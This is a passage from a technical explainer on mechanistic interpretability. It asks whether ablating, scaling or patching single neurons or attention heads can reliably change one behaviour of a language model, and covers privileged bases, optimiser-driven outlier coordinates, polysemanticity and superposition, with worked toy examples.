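# Whether editing single neurons or attention heads can reliably change one behaviour of a language model

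## What a component edit is and what it assumes

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Component editing changes the model's behaviour by scaling, silencing or shifting the activity of a few internal parts, usually single neurons or attention heads, while the model runs. The aim is to change one behaviour and nothing else, for instance to make answers more truthful by shifting a few attention heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, count the suppression of toxic outputs among the method's successes. The practice grew out of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to work out which computations inside a trained network produce its outputs. It uses that field's main experiment, which is to disturb a part and see what changes. Controlling a model this way is much more demanding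 than running the experiment, because the disturbance must leave other behaviours unchanged as well as show that the part matters.

### The parts of the model

The model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in a small model and can run to tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer then adds something to that vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all layers pass information through it. A layer has two blocks, an attention block and then an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, which some papers call a feed-forward network). If r is the stream at one token before the layer and r′ the stream after it, then

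r′ = r + (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) + m

where a₁ to aₙ are the outputs of the layer's n attention heads and m is the output of the MLP. The heads take r as their input. The MLP takes r with the head outputs already added. A normalisation step rescales the input of each block, and the equation leaves it out.

An attention head moves information between tokens. It computes an attention pattern, a set of weights over the current and earlier tokens, and uses those weights to average transformed copies of their streams. Textbooks usually describe the heads' outputs as stacked together and multiplied by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues show that this is the same as multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the results, so it makes sense to talk of removing one head and keeping the rest. But each head works in its own small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, with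 room for many different signals.

The MLP treats each token separately. It computes a long list of activations s₁, s₂, … from the stream by way of a non-linear function, and a final matrix, the down-projection, then multiplies each activation by a fixed vector and adds up the results:

m = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + sₖvₖ

A neuron is one of these activations, taken just before the down-projection, as in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Each neuron thus has one value per token and adds to the stream along one fixed direction. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied models with two to four billion parameters and counted between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in each, compared with 234 to 1,188 attention heads and MLP blocks.

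### Kinds of edit

Most edits overwrite a component's activation. Scaling multiplies it by a constant. Ablation replaces it with zero, its average over some dataset, or its value on another input (resampling). Patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces it with its value on a chosen input, typically one that differs from the original in a single respect.

A component's activation varies around a usual level. Zero ablation removes both the level and the variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) points out for attention heads. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts all such edits on one scale, using two inputs that differ only in the property of interest, such as a true statement and its false twin. The component's value on the original input is a dose of +1, its value on the twin is −1, and the midpoint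 between the two is 0. If m is the midpoint, Δ is the twin's value minus the original value, and v is the value the edit writes in, the dose is 2(m − v)/Δ.

Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, with a dataset average of 2.

| Edit | True statement: value | Dose | False statement: value | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | +1 | 1 | +1 |
| Halve | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | +1.5 |
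| Set to zero | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| Set to the average | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Patch from the twin | 1 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

In this case, halving the neuron's activation makes the true statement register as mildly false and the false statement as more false than before, rather than just weakening the neuron's signal. Zero ablation has the same effect more strongly, at doses well outside the range from −1 to +1 where natural activations lie. Of the three edits, only replacing the activation with its dataset average removes the distinction between true and false and does nothing else. It does so here because that average happens to be at the midpoint.

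The choice of replacement value matters more in some studies than in others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that silencing five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, reduced performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Performance on general tasks fell by about 1% with either method. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) also found the same overall pattern with zero, mean and patched values in a 32-billion-parameter model, although it favours patching because the other two can produce activations that never occur in normal use. In the tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, however, mean ablation often failed to distinguish one group of heads from another. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron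 Ablation in Attention Heads*, found that resampling usually did the most damage, and that the least damaging method depended on the model and the setting. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports that the choice of metric and reference data can also change the result. The measured effect of an ablation therefore means little unless the replacement value is known.

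To use a steering vector, the editor adds a fixed vector v directly to the stream r at some layer, in a direction meant to push the output towards a property. Changing a neuron's activation from s to s* also adds a vector to the stream, equal to (s* − s) times that neuron's fixed vector. A neuron edit therefore amounts to a steering vector whose direction is set by the weights and whose length varies with the input.

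The effect of adding v at one layer need not be predictable, even though the stream is a sum. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that the change ten layers later is not simply v, because every MLP and normalisation step in between responds non-linearly to the altered stream. Additive edits often work, but this is an empirical finding about trained models, and the equation above does not guarantee it.

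Editors also rely on three learned tools. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations while the model stays frozen. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this caution to probing in general. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary, which typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the stream has dimensions. Its training penalises both poor reconstruction and heavy use of the dictionary. Each feature has a direction that an editor can scale or remove instead of a neuron. A transcoder has a similar sparse dictionary but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it approximates the MLP's computation and not just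 the activations at one point. Neither SAEs nor transcoders reproduce the original model exactly.

### Two features in two neurons

A feature is a property of the input or upcoming output that the model represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature as a direction in the space of activations, so an activation vector is a sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. An example with two neurons and two features helps distinguish three ideas that people often confuse.

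Let the features have strengths x₁ and x₂, and let their directions be perpendicular but turned by an angle t from the neurons' own axes:

d₁ = (cos t, sin t) and d₂ = (−sin t, cos t)

The two neurons then have the activations

n₁ = x₁ cos t − x₂ sin t
n₂ = x₁ sin t + x₂ cos t

A later layer can recover feature 1 exactly by computing n₁ cos t + n₂ sin t, which equals x₁, and feature 2 by computing −n₁ sin t + n₂ cos t, which equals x₂. Now set neuron 1 to zero. The same two readouts become

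feature 1: n₂ sin t = x₁ sin² t + x₂ sin t cos t
feature 2: n₂ cos t = x₂ cos² t + x₁ sin t cos t

| Angle t | Feature 1 keeps | Feature 2 keeps | Each picks up of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 20° | 12% | 88% | 0.32 |
| 30° | 25% | 75% | 0.43 |
| 45° | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 90° | 100% | 0% | 0 |

At 0° the edit removes feature 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged, as intended. At 30° a quarter of feature 1 survives, and 0.43 of each feature leaks into the readout of the other. At 45° the two readouts are identical, so no later layer can distinguish the features. At 90° the edit removes feature 2 instead of feature 1.

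An edit along the feature's own direction avoids these problems. Subtracting x₁d₁ from the activation vector leaves x₂d₂, whose readouts are 0 for feature 1 and x₂ for feature 2. Neither readout depends on the angle t, so the edit removes feature 1 and leaves feature 2 unchanged for every t.

A feature is coordinate-aligned when its direction lies along one coordinate or within one component, which in the example happens only at 0° and 90°. Features are disentangled when an editor can change them one at a time, which in the example is possible at every angle. A behaviour is localised when it depends on only a few of the model's parts. At 45°, a behaviour that uses only feature 1 depends equally on both neurons, but in a model with 300,000 neurons it is still highly localised. A behaviour can also be spread out even though the feature it uses is aligned. This would happen if feature 1 lay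 exactly along neuron 1 while forty other neurons held copies of it.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, built a small network of this kind, with a rotation of 20°. It computes the logical AND of two inputs and counts any output above zero as "true". For the inputs false and true, the output is −1.2. If the first hidden unit held the first input, patching that unit with its value on the inputs true and true would flip the answer to "true". Instead, the output rises only to −0.26, and the answer stays "false". The same patch along the rotated axis gives 0.08, which is correct. Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns such a rotation from examples. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that patching individual neurons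 can often be treated as the special case with no rotation.

The clean edit requires finding d₁, which takes labelled examples or a trained dictionary, whereas the architecture already defines the neurons and heads. The toy example also has two dimensions for its two features. When a model stores more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular, so removing one slightly disturbs others at any angle.

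With attention heads, however, a feature can lie entirely within a head's output without aligning with any single coordinate of that output. Zeroing the head then removes the whole feature, along with anything else the head was carrying.

### The five premises

Someone who silences neuron 1 to remove feature 1 assumes, among other things, that t is near zero. The full argument for component editing has five premises.

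1. **The coordinates or component boundaries are special.** Something in the architecture or the training makes features line up with single neurons or fall inside single heads. Without that, t could be any angle, and there would be no reason to expect it near zero.

2. **The component carries one property.** Even in favourable coordinates a neuron may respond to several unrelated features, and an edit to it changes them all.

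3. **The behaviour runs through few components, and no others take over.** Kadem and Zheng describe the trouble that redundancy causes: if two heads do the same job, removing either one has little effect, and both look unimportant until someone removes them together. Ahmad and colleagues found another obstacle in neurons that already push against the main signal in the unedited model. When an editor weakens that signal, their opposition shrinks with it, and part of the behaviour survives.

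4. **The selection method finds those components.** Patching every neuron separately takes one run of the model per neuron, which is hundreds of thousands of runs for a single prompt. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual shortcut, attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from two forward passes and one backward pass. Other editors rank components by probe accuracy or by the size of their activations. All of these are stand-ins for the effect of the edit itself.

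5. **The edit leaves other behaviours alone.** This can fail even when the second premise holds. A neuron might represent nothing except that the subject of a sentence is plural, and the model might use that fact for verbs, for pronouns and for counting.

Some failures of these assumptions are easier to work around than others. If single components are not the right units to edit, an edit along a learned direction may still work where the component edit fails. Redundancy requires editing more components at once, which is awkward but possible. When one property serves several behaviours, choosing different units will not help, because even a perfect edit to that property affects all of them. Sometimes a failed assumption matters little in practice. For example, a neuron with five unrelated uses can still be a good target if the other four rarely come up where the model is deployed.

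### What makes an edit reliable

A reliable edit has a large effect on the target behaviour, little effect on others, and the same result on inputs that were not used to choose the components.

Size needs a yardstick, because removing almost any part of a network costs something. Li and Subramani compare the chosen components with a random set of the same number and type:

necessity = (accuracy after the random ablation − accuracy after the chosen ablation) ÷ accuracy with no ablation

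The evidence for the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B looks convincing by this standard. Silencing them lowered GSM8K performance by roughly 40%, while silencing five random heads lowered it by about 6%, with a standard deviation nearly as large.

Testing whether an edit is selective requires measuring other behaviours, and the choice of those behaviours matters a good deal. When the target is a single property, the natural measures are how often an edit changes that property (the cause score) and how often it leaves the others unchanged (the isolation score). For whole tasks, Li and Subramani compare how much a task suffers when its own components are removed with how much it suffers, on average, when components chosen for other tasks are removed. *PatchBench* (2026) starts from 50 prompts on which a given model failed, applies a steering method, and then tests the model on similar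 prompts and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. An edit could easily leave the MMLU score intact and still worsen the answers to similar prompts, where interference is most likely.

The test on new inputs is the easiest to run. Li and Subramani chose components using 1,000 examples of a task and measured the effect on 200 others. They also checked whether the same components recurred across examples, which depended on component size. For whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the components that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of 88.6% of those used in any single example. But removing a task's own set hurt that task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing the sets chosen for other tasks. Sets of single neurons were much more selective, but the recurring neurons made up a median of only 3.9% of those used in any single example. On most tasks, removing either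 kind of set did clearly more damage than removing random ones, so measuring only the size of the effect would not have revealed either problem.

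## When the coordinates of an activation mean anything: the privileged basis

Component editing first assumes that features line up with single neurons or fall inside single heads. Algebra can test part of this assumption. Suppose we rotate the coordinates of one activation vector in a trained model. If a matching change to the weights restores exactly the same outputs, the rotated model behaves identically on every input, though each of its coordinates is a mixture of the original ones. The architecture then gives no reason to expect the original coordinates to mean anything. If no change to the weights can undo the rotation, the architecture treats the original coordinates differently from rotated ones, and they form a privileged basis. Training can also privilege coordinates that the architecture does not.

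A rotation here means multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q. It preserves all lengths and angles, and multiplying by the transpose Qᵀ undoes it.

### The residual stream

Every block reads the stream r through one matrix, W_in, and writes to it through another, W_out. If f stands for whatever the block does in between, then

r′ = r + W_out f(W_in r)

Now replace r with Qr, W_in with W_inQᵀ, and W_out with QW_out:

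Qr + QW_out f(W_inQᵀQr) = Q(r + W_out f(W_in r)) = Qr′

Inside the block, QᵀQ cancels, so f receives the same input as before. The new stream is the old stream rotated, at this layer and every later one. If we also rotate the initial token vectors, and undo the rotation in the final matrix that turns the stream into predictions, the output is identical.

In the earlier example with two features, this makes the angle t arbitrary. One copy of a model could hold feature 1 at 0° in the stream and another at 45°, and no user could tell the copies apart. Setting the first stream coordinate to zero would remove all of feature 1 from the first copy and half of it from the second.

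Without normalisation, any invertible matrix could take the place of Q, but normalisation narrows the choice. RMSNorm, the usual method in recent models, divides the vector by its overall size, which a rotation does not change. *SliceGPT* (2024) uses this to prove that rotating the stream leaves the output of such a model unchanged. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, but an engineer can fold those scales into the next weight matrix. The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, this singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *SliceGPT* moves the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, after which the stream can again be rotated without changing the output.

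*QuaRot* (2024) uses this freedom to rotate a model before rounding its numbers to four bits, because a few very large coordinates would otherwise make the rounding inaccurate. The rotation spreads those large values across many coordinates without changing the function the model computes.

### MLP neurons

The MLP's hidden layer does not allow this, because a non-linear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs 1 and −1, ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, gives activations of 1 and 0. Rotating these activations by 45° gives 0.71 and 0.71. But rotating the inputs by 45° first gives 1.41 and 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged. So rotating the weights that feed the neurons does not simply rotate the activations.

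Many current models use a more elaborate design, SwiGLU, which computes two lists of numbers from the stream, applies a smooth non-linear function to one list, and multiplies the two entry by entry. *GaugeQuant* (Bento and Seabra, 2026) shows that both the function and the multiplication block a rotation of the neurons. Bento and Seabra also tested rotating the neurons anyway to make activations easier to round, as in *QuaRot*. In the attention layers, they could merge a rotation of the values into the weights with no extra computation. In the MLP, the rotation had to stay as an extra multiplication every time the model ran, which added 3.2–5.1% to the MLP block's running time at the dimensions of LLaMA-2 7B.

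An engineer can still reorder the neurons, or double one neuron's activation and halve the vector it adds to the stream, without changing the model's output. Neither change mixes neurons, so single neurons are well-defined units in a way that single stream coordinates are not. This does not show that any feature lines up with a single neuron. A feature could lie at 45° between two neurons even though the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

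The basis also stops being privileged after the down-projection, which maps the MLP's activations back into the coordinates of the residual stream. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits built from MLP activations are smaller than those built from MLP outputs.

### Attention heads

The transformed copies of the stream that an attention head averages are its value vectors, and the head multiplies their average by its output matrix. If A is the attention pattern, V has the value vectors as its rows, and O is the output matrix, the head adds AVO to the stream. For any rotation R,

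A(VR)(RᵀO) = AVO

The attention pattern mixes tokens but not coordinates, so applying the rotation R before or after it gives the same result. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) notes that any invertible matrix would work as well as R, since only the product of the value and output matrices matters. Bento and Seabra add that rotations leave weight decay, a common training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, unchanged, while most other invertible matrices change it. With or without weight decay, there is no reason to expect any single coordinate of a head's value vector to mean anything.

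The boundary between heads is generally meaningful because each head has its own attention pattern. Suppose one head attends to the previous word and another to the subject of the sentence. A coordinate that mixed their values would need both patterns at once, and no head has both. Reordering the heads therefore leaves the model's computation unchanged, but mixing them generally does not. The exception is a pair of heads whose patterns are always identical, and the more similar two heads' patterns are, the less the boundary between them matters.

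Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of value vectors but keep their own attention patterns and output matrices. Bento and Seabra show that the same rotation must therefore apply to every head in a group. Editing a shared value vector also affects every head in the group. An edit can be limited to one head by changing that head's output after the values are averaged.

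The coordinates of queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention pattern, are less arbitrary. Rotary position encoding rotates pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, and each pair rotates at its own rate. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) explains that the only changes of coordinates compatible with this are a rotation and a rescaling within each pair. With both rotary encoding and grouping, the paper counts G × D numbers that can still be chosen freely, for G groups and D dimensions per head, compared with H × D² for H separate heads with neither. For 32 heads of 128 dimensions, using rotary encoding and 8 groups reduces the count from 524,288 to 1,024.

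| Place | Changes that leave the output identical | Unit that the architecture marks out |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Any rotation | None |
| MLP hidden layer | Reordering and rescaling neurons | The neuron |
| Values inside a head | Any rotation, shared within a group | The head |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | Rotation and rescaling within each pair | The pair of coordinates |

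### Why some stream coordinates stand out anyway

If the stream's coordinates were arbitrary, a large feature would spread thinly across them. In a stream of 1,280 dimensions, a random direction typically puts about 1/√1280 of its length, or 3%, on each coordinate. But in trained models, Tim Dettmers had found stream coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah of Anthropic investigated the cause in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (2023), using a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of its 1,280 stream coordinates reached values above 6 or below −6.

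To avoid depending on a threshold, they measured kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. In many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction, or of a sum of random directions, look like draws from a bell curve, so a stream without special coordinates should also have a kurtosis of 3. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

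Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values. If 1,279 coordinates were at 1 or −1 and one was at 20, the kurtosis would be about 73. A high kurtosis is therefore good evidence that some coordinates are special, but it gives very little evidence about the rest.

LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, since it was the one notable step in the model's forward computation that depended on the residual stream's coordinates. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm with a single scale for all coordinates. The model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, slightly worse.

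A model might benefit from keeping its largest features in coordinates of their own, because computer arithmetic has limited precision and adding numbers of very different sizes loses accuracy. But in one experiment, rotating the trained model barely changed its prediction error, and using a different random seed at the start of training changed it much more.

The most informative experiment put fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers during training. In one model, every layer used the same rotation. The stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the rotated vectors that the layers worked with had the same extreme values as in an ordinary model. In a second model, every read and write used a different rotation, and the extreme values almost vanished from those vectors as well. Both models learned as well as the baseline. So a transformer can work without outlier coordinates,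 and they become large only when many layers compute in the same coordinates.

That left Adam, the standard algorithm for updating a model's weights. Adam divides the running average of each weight's gradient by a measure of that gradient's recent size:

step ∝ average gradient ÷ √(average squared gradient)

Suppose the gradient for two weights stays at (10, 1). Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a simpler optimizer, moves the weights in the direction (10, 1). Adam moves both by about the same amount, in the direction (1, 1). If we first rotate the coordinates so that the gradient lies along one axis, Adam moves the weights along that axis, which is the direction (10, 1) in the old coordinates. Rotating the coordinates therefore changes Adam's path but not SGD's. Elhage and colleagues settled on Adam as the explanation by elimination, and they called this conclusion provisional because another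 mechanism could still be involved.

A direct comparison has since supported them. In a 12-million-parameter model trained with Adam on children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100. With SGD, it stayed near 0 throughout training, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same prediction error. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) also found fewer outliers with SGD. It compared Adam-like optimisers with versions that apply the same kind of update in rotated coordinates, and its results suggest that large, separate learning rates for individual weights are an important cause of outliers.

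At a larger scale, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with a different optimiser, Muon, had an excess kurtosis of 0.04, compared with more than 1,800 in standard models. This shows that a model of useful size can be trained without outliers, but not how much the optimiser contributed, because the model's designers also changed the normalisation and the way tokens enter the stream.

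All of this concerns how large the coordinates become, and a very large coordinate may or may not correspond to a property that an editor would want to change.

### Why a feature might settle on one neuron

A separate line of theory from neuroscience addresses coordinate alignment itself. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) asked why single neurons in the brain often respond to single properties. Their word for coordinate-aligned is "disentangled". Their explanation relies on the assumptions that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that activity uses energy.

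Let two independent features vary between −a and a, and let two neurons represent them at an angle t, as in the earlier example. Each neuron then needs a constant baseline to keep its activity from going below zero. The baseline must cover the worst case, in which both features push the neuron down at once, so it equals a(cos t + sin t) for angles between 0° and 90°. The energy that goes into the two baselines is

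2a²(cos t + sin t)² = 2a²(1 + sin 2t)

This part of the energy is 2a² at 0°, 3.3a² at 20° and 4a² at 45°. The rest depends on how much the neurons vary, which is fixed in the theory, so the lowest-energy arrangement gives each neuron one feature.

Whittington and colleagues prove this for simple linear representations and extend it to data in which the features are already mixed. They later corrected the theorem for mixed data by adding assumptions, including that the neurons depend linearly on the features. In their experiments, small networks learned one feature per neuron only when every constraint was present. Deeper ReLU networks behaved similarly, but when the inputs mixed the features non-linearly, only the later layers separated them.

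The theory does not determine how many neurons represent a feature. Four copies of a neuron at half strength have the same total energy as one at full strength, so several neurons can redundantly represent one feature even when alignment is perfect.

Independence is a stronger condition than necessary. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) shows that separation into different neurons depends on whether the features reach their extremes together. For example, if two uncorrelated features each have a lowest value of −1, two separate neurons need baselines of 1 each, for a total penalty of 1² + 1² = 2. If both features can be at −1 together, a neuron that adds them needs a baseline of 2, for a penalty of 4, so separate neurons are better. If their sum never falls below −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a baseline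 of only 1.2 and has the lower penalty, 1.44. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single data point switched the best solution from separate to mixed neurons. In non-linear networks, removing the corners of the data caused far more mixing than removing data from the middle.

The theory gives a good reason to expect features to align with neurons in some networks, but a much weaker one in language models. Dorrell and colleagues compare non-negativity to ReLU and the energy penalty on weights to weight decay. But SwiGLU activations can be negative, because one of the two lists of numbers it multiplies can have either sign. In the paper's analysis, the penalty on activity causes the separation, and ordinary language-model training has no such penalty. The main theorem also assumes more neurons than features, an assumption that fails under superposition.

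### How far real coordinates line up with features

Instead of relying on theory, researchers can rotate a trained model's activations and see what is lost. The idea goes back to Network Dissection, a 2017 study of vision networks by David Bau and colleagues. They gradually rotated a layer's units and counted how many still matched a recognisable concept, such as an object or a texture. The count fell as the rotation increased, even though the layer still held the same information.

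De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a test of this kind on 12 language models from six families, the largest with three billion parameters. They rotated the residual stream after each block rather than the MLP neurons. Algebraically, the residual stream should have no privileged basis, so any effect must come from training or a small asymmetry in the architecture.

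Their score compares a model's coordinates with a set of targets, which can be the coordinates of another model, points in a brain scan, or linguistic properties. For each target, they find the coordinate that correlates with it most strongly on some of the inputs, then measure that pair's correlation on held-out inputs. They repeat this while turning the coordinates step by step towards a random rotation, and average the results over ten such rotations. They also search for the rotation that gives the highest score. A random rotation would score just as well as the model's own coordinates if those were arbitrary, while no rotation could score higher if they were perfectly aligned.

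The average score between models, measured on 627 sentences, was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The score after rotation is well above zero partly because the procedure picks the best of hundreds of coordinates for each target. The difference was only 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027), but it was positive for all 12 pairs of models. Two copies of the same model with different random seeds matched better, at 0.30, and lost about as much under rotation as the other pairs.

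The same pattern appeared when the targets were brain scans of people reading those sentences. Rotation lowered the score from 0.065 to 0.054 (17%) in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 (27%) in another, and all 12 models lost accuracy in both. The scores are low because the scans are noisy. Responses at even the most reliable points in the brain correlated across sessions at only about 0.09 and 0.13. The second experiment's result became marginal when the matching took the sign of the correlation into account, which de Varda and colleagues attribute to a peculiarity of one model, GPT-2 XL.

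For editing, the linguistic properties matter most.

| Property | Advantage of original over random coordinates | Models with an advantage | Score with the best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical correctness | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Membership of a category | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Sensory ratings of words | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
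| Emotional ratings of words | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

The best rotation scored higher than the original coordinates in every model and on every target, usually by a wide margin. The gap was smaller for the brain data. When de Varda and colleagues included all the language-responsive points in the brain, the scores in the first experiment were 0.037 for random coordinates, 0.044 for the original ones and 0.057 for the best rotation. The original coordinates were therefore about a third of the way from random to best.

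A single rotation could serve all the linguistic properties, with scores within 0.015 of those from separate rotations, so an editor would not need a different set of axes for each property. This is less surprising given that the properties amount to only 23 separate targets and even the smaller models have hundreds of coordinates.

Two further results suggest where the alignment comes from. A simple linear readout of a property concentrated its weight on fewer coordinates in the original basis than in any random rotation tested. In Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, the advantage between models that differed only in their random seed grew from about 0.003 before training, which was not distinguishable from zero, to 0.014 at the end. Much of that growth came after about 60 billion tokens. Training therefore produces most of the effect, which is consistent with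 the Adam explanation but does not test it. The three Mamba models, which have no attention layers, showed the same pattern as the transformers.

### What a small, consistent gap allows an editor to do

The effect is very unlikely to be a fluke because it is consistent across 12 models, but that doesn't show it is large enough to use. If the coordinates were uncorrelated and equally variable, and a property lay entirely along one direction in the stream, a correlation of 0.27 between a coordinate and that property would put the two at an angle of 74°. Setting the coordinate to zero would then remove about 7% of the property, or about 6% if the correlation were 0.25. Real coordinates are correlated, so these percentages are only a guide, but either edit would fall far short of removing the whole property.

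De Varda and colleagues also measured correlations and did not edit anything, so, as with probes, the model may not use what a coordinate tracks. Their results justify searching the original coordinates for a property, since a few of them carry more of the readout than a few random directions would. For changing the property, an edit along a learned direction seems better, because the original coordinates do much worse than the best rotation.

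That advice applies to the stream. The study provides no equivalent figures for MLP neurons. Features are more likely to align with these neurons than with stream coordinates because of the MLP's non-linear function. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a stream coordinate receiving most of its input from a few MLP neurons could inherit what those neurons respond to. Nobody has yet confirmed this, but if it is right, the slight alignment in the stream comes from a stronger alignment in the MLP, and editing the neurons would work better than editing the stream.

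## What one neuron responds to

The second premise is that a component carries only one property. Researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to one feature and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Polysemanticity is easy to confuse with superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, and with distributed representation, in which one feature spreads over several neurons. Each of the three can occur without the other two, and they cause different problems for anyone editing a model.

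A layer could have two neurons, one that activates positively on French text and negatively on computer code, and another that is always inactive. The first neuron would be polysemantic, even though the layer has a dimension for each feature and neither feature is spread over several neurons. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which random starting weights led to polysemantic neurons even in networks with enough capacity to keep the features apart.

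A model might have four neurons, two that respond only to French and two that respond only to code. Each feature is distributed across two neurons, but no neuron is polysemantic. An editor has to silence both French neurons to remove French, and doing so leaves code intact.

Superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons. For example, a two-dimensional residual stream can represent three features whose directions are 120° apart, and the stream has no neurons that could be polysemantic. This cannot happen in an MLP layer. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) points out, if a layer has more features than neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature.

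Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so finding a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition. In the earlier example at 45°, both neurons respond to both features, but the two features fit in two dimensions, so an edit along the right direction can change one without changing the other. Under superposition, no choice of directions separates all the features perfectly.

### How a layer stores more features than it has dimensions

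In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, with a ReLU at the end. The number of features the networks kept depended on how often the features were active. When the features were active most of the time, the networks represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the networks kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was inactive 90% of the time, they kept all five, in directions that formed a pentagon.

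In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the others are 144° apart. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, the readouts along the five directions are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The last four values are interference, because those features are inactive. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. If the network subtracts 0.31 from every readout before applying ReLU, the other two also become zero. This leaves feature 1 at 0.69, and larger weights can restore it to 1.

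This breaks down when the wrong features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the readouts are

0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5

After the subtraction and the ReLU, only feature 2 remains, even though it was inactive. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rarely active together. If five independent features are each active 10% of the time, two or more are active together on 8% of inputs. If each is active half the time, this happens on 81% of inputs.

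The number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a layer with thousands of neurons could in principle store far more features than it has neurons, with only a little interference between any two features.

Elhage and colleagues see two opposing pressures on MLP neurons. The non-linear function encourages features to line up with individual neurons, while superposition discourages this. In 2022, they thought neurons that respond to only one feature were rare in large language models, but they also said it was very unclear how closely their small networks resembled real ones.

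### Silencing one neuron out of 64

Suppose feature A is spread evenly over 64 neurons, with a weight of 1/8 on each. When A has strength 1, each neuron has an activation of 1/8. The readout multiplies each activation by 1/8 and adds up the results, which gives 64 × 1/64 = 1. Silencing one neuron removes one term, so the readout falls to 63/64, or about 98.4% of its original value.

The same neurons can carry other features. They have room for 64 perpendicular directions in which every weight is 1/8 or −1/8, so all 64 features can use every neuron. Silencing one neuron barely changes A and disturbs each of the other 63 features by a similar amount. Each of those features weakens by 1/64 when it is active. When it is inactive and A is active, its readout changes from zero to 1/64 or −1/64, because one of the terms that used to cancel is missing.

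Silencing 32 of the 64 neurons halves A's strength, but it also halves the strength of every other feature. Removing A completely requires silencing all 64 neurons, which removes every other feature too. Subtracting A along its own direction would leave the other 63 features unchanged, as in the two-neuron example.

### The older case against single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in real language models. They trained probes for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a few neurons.

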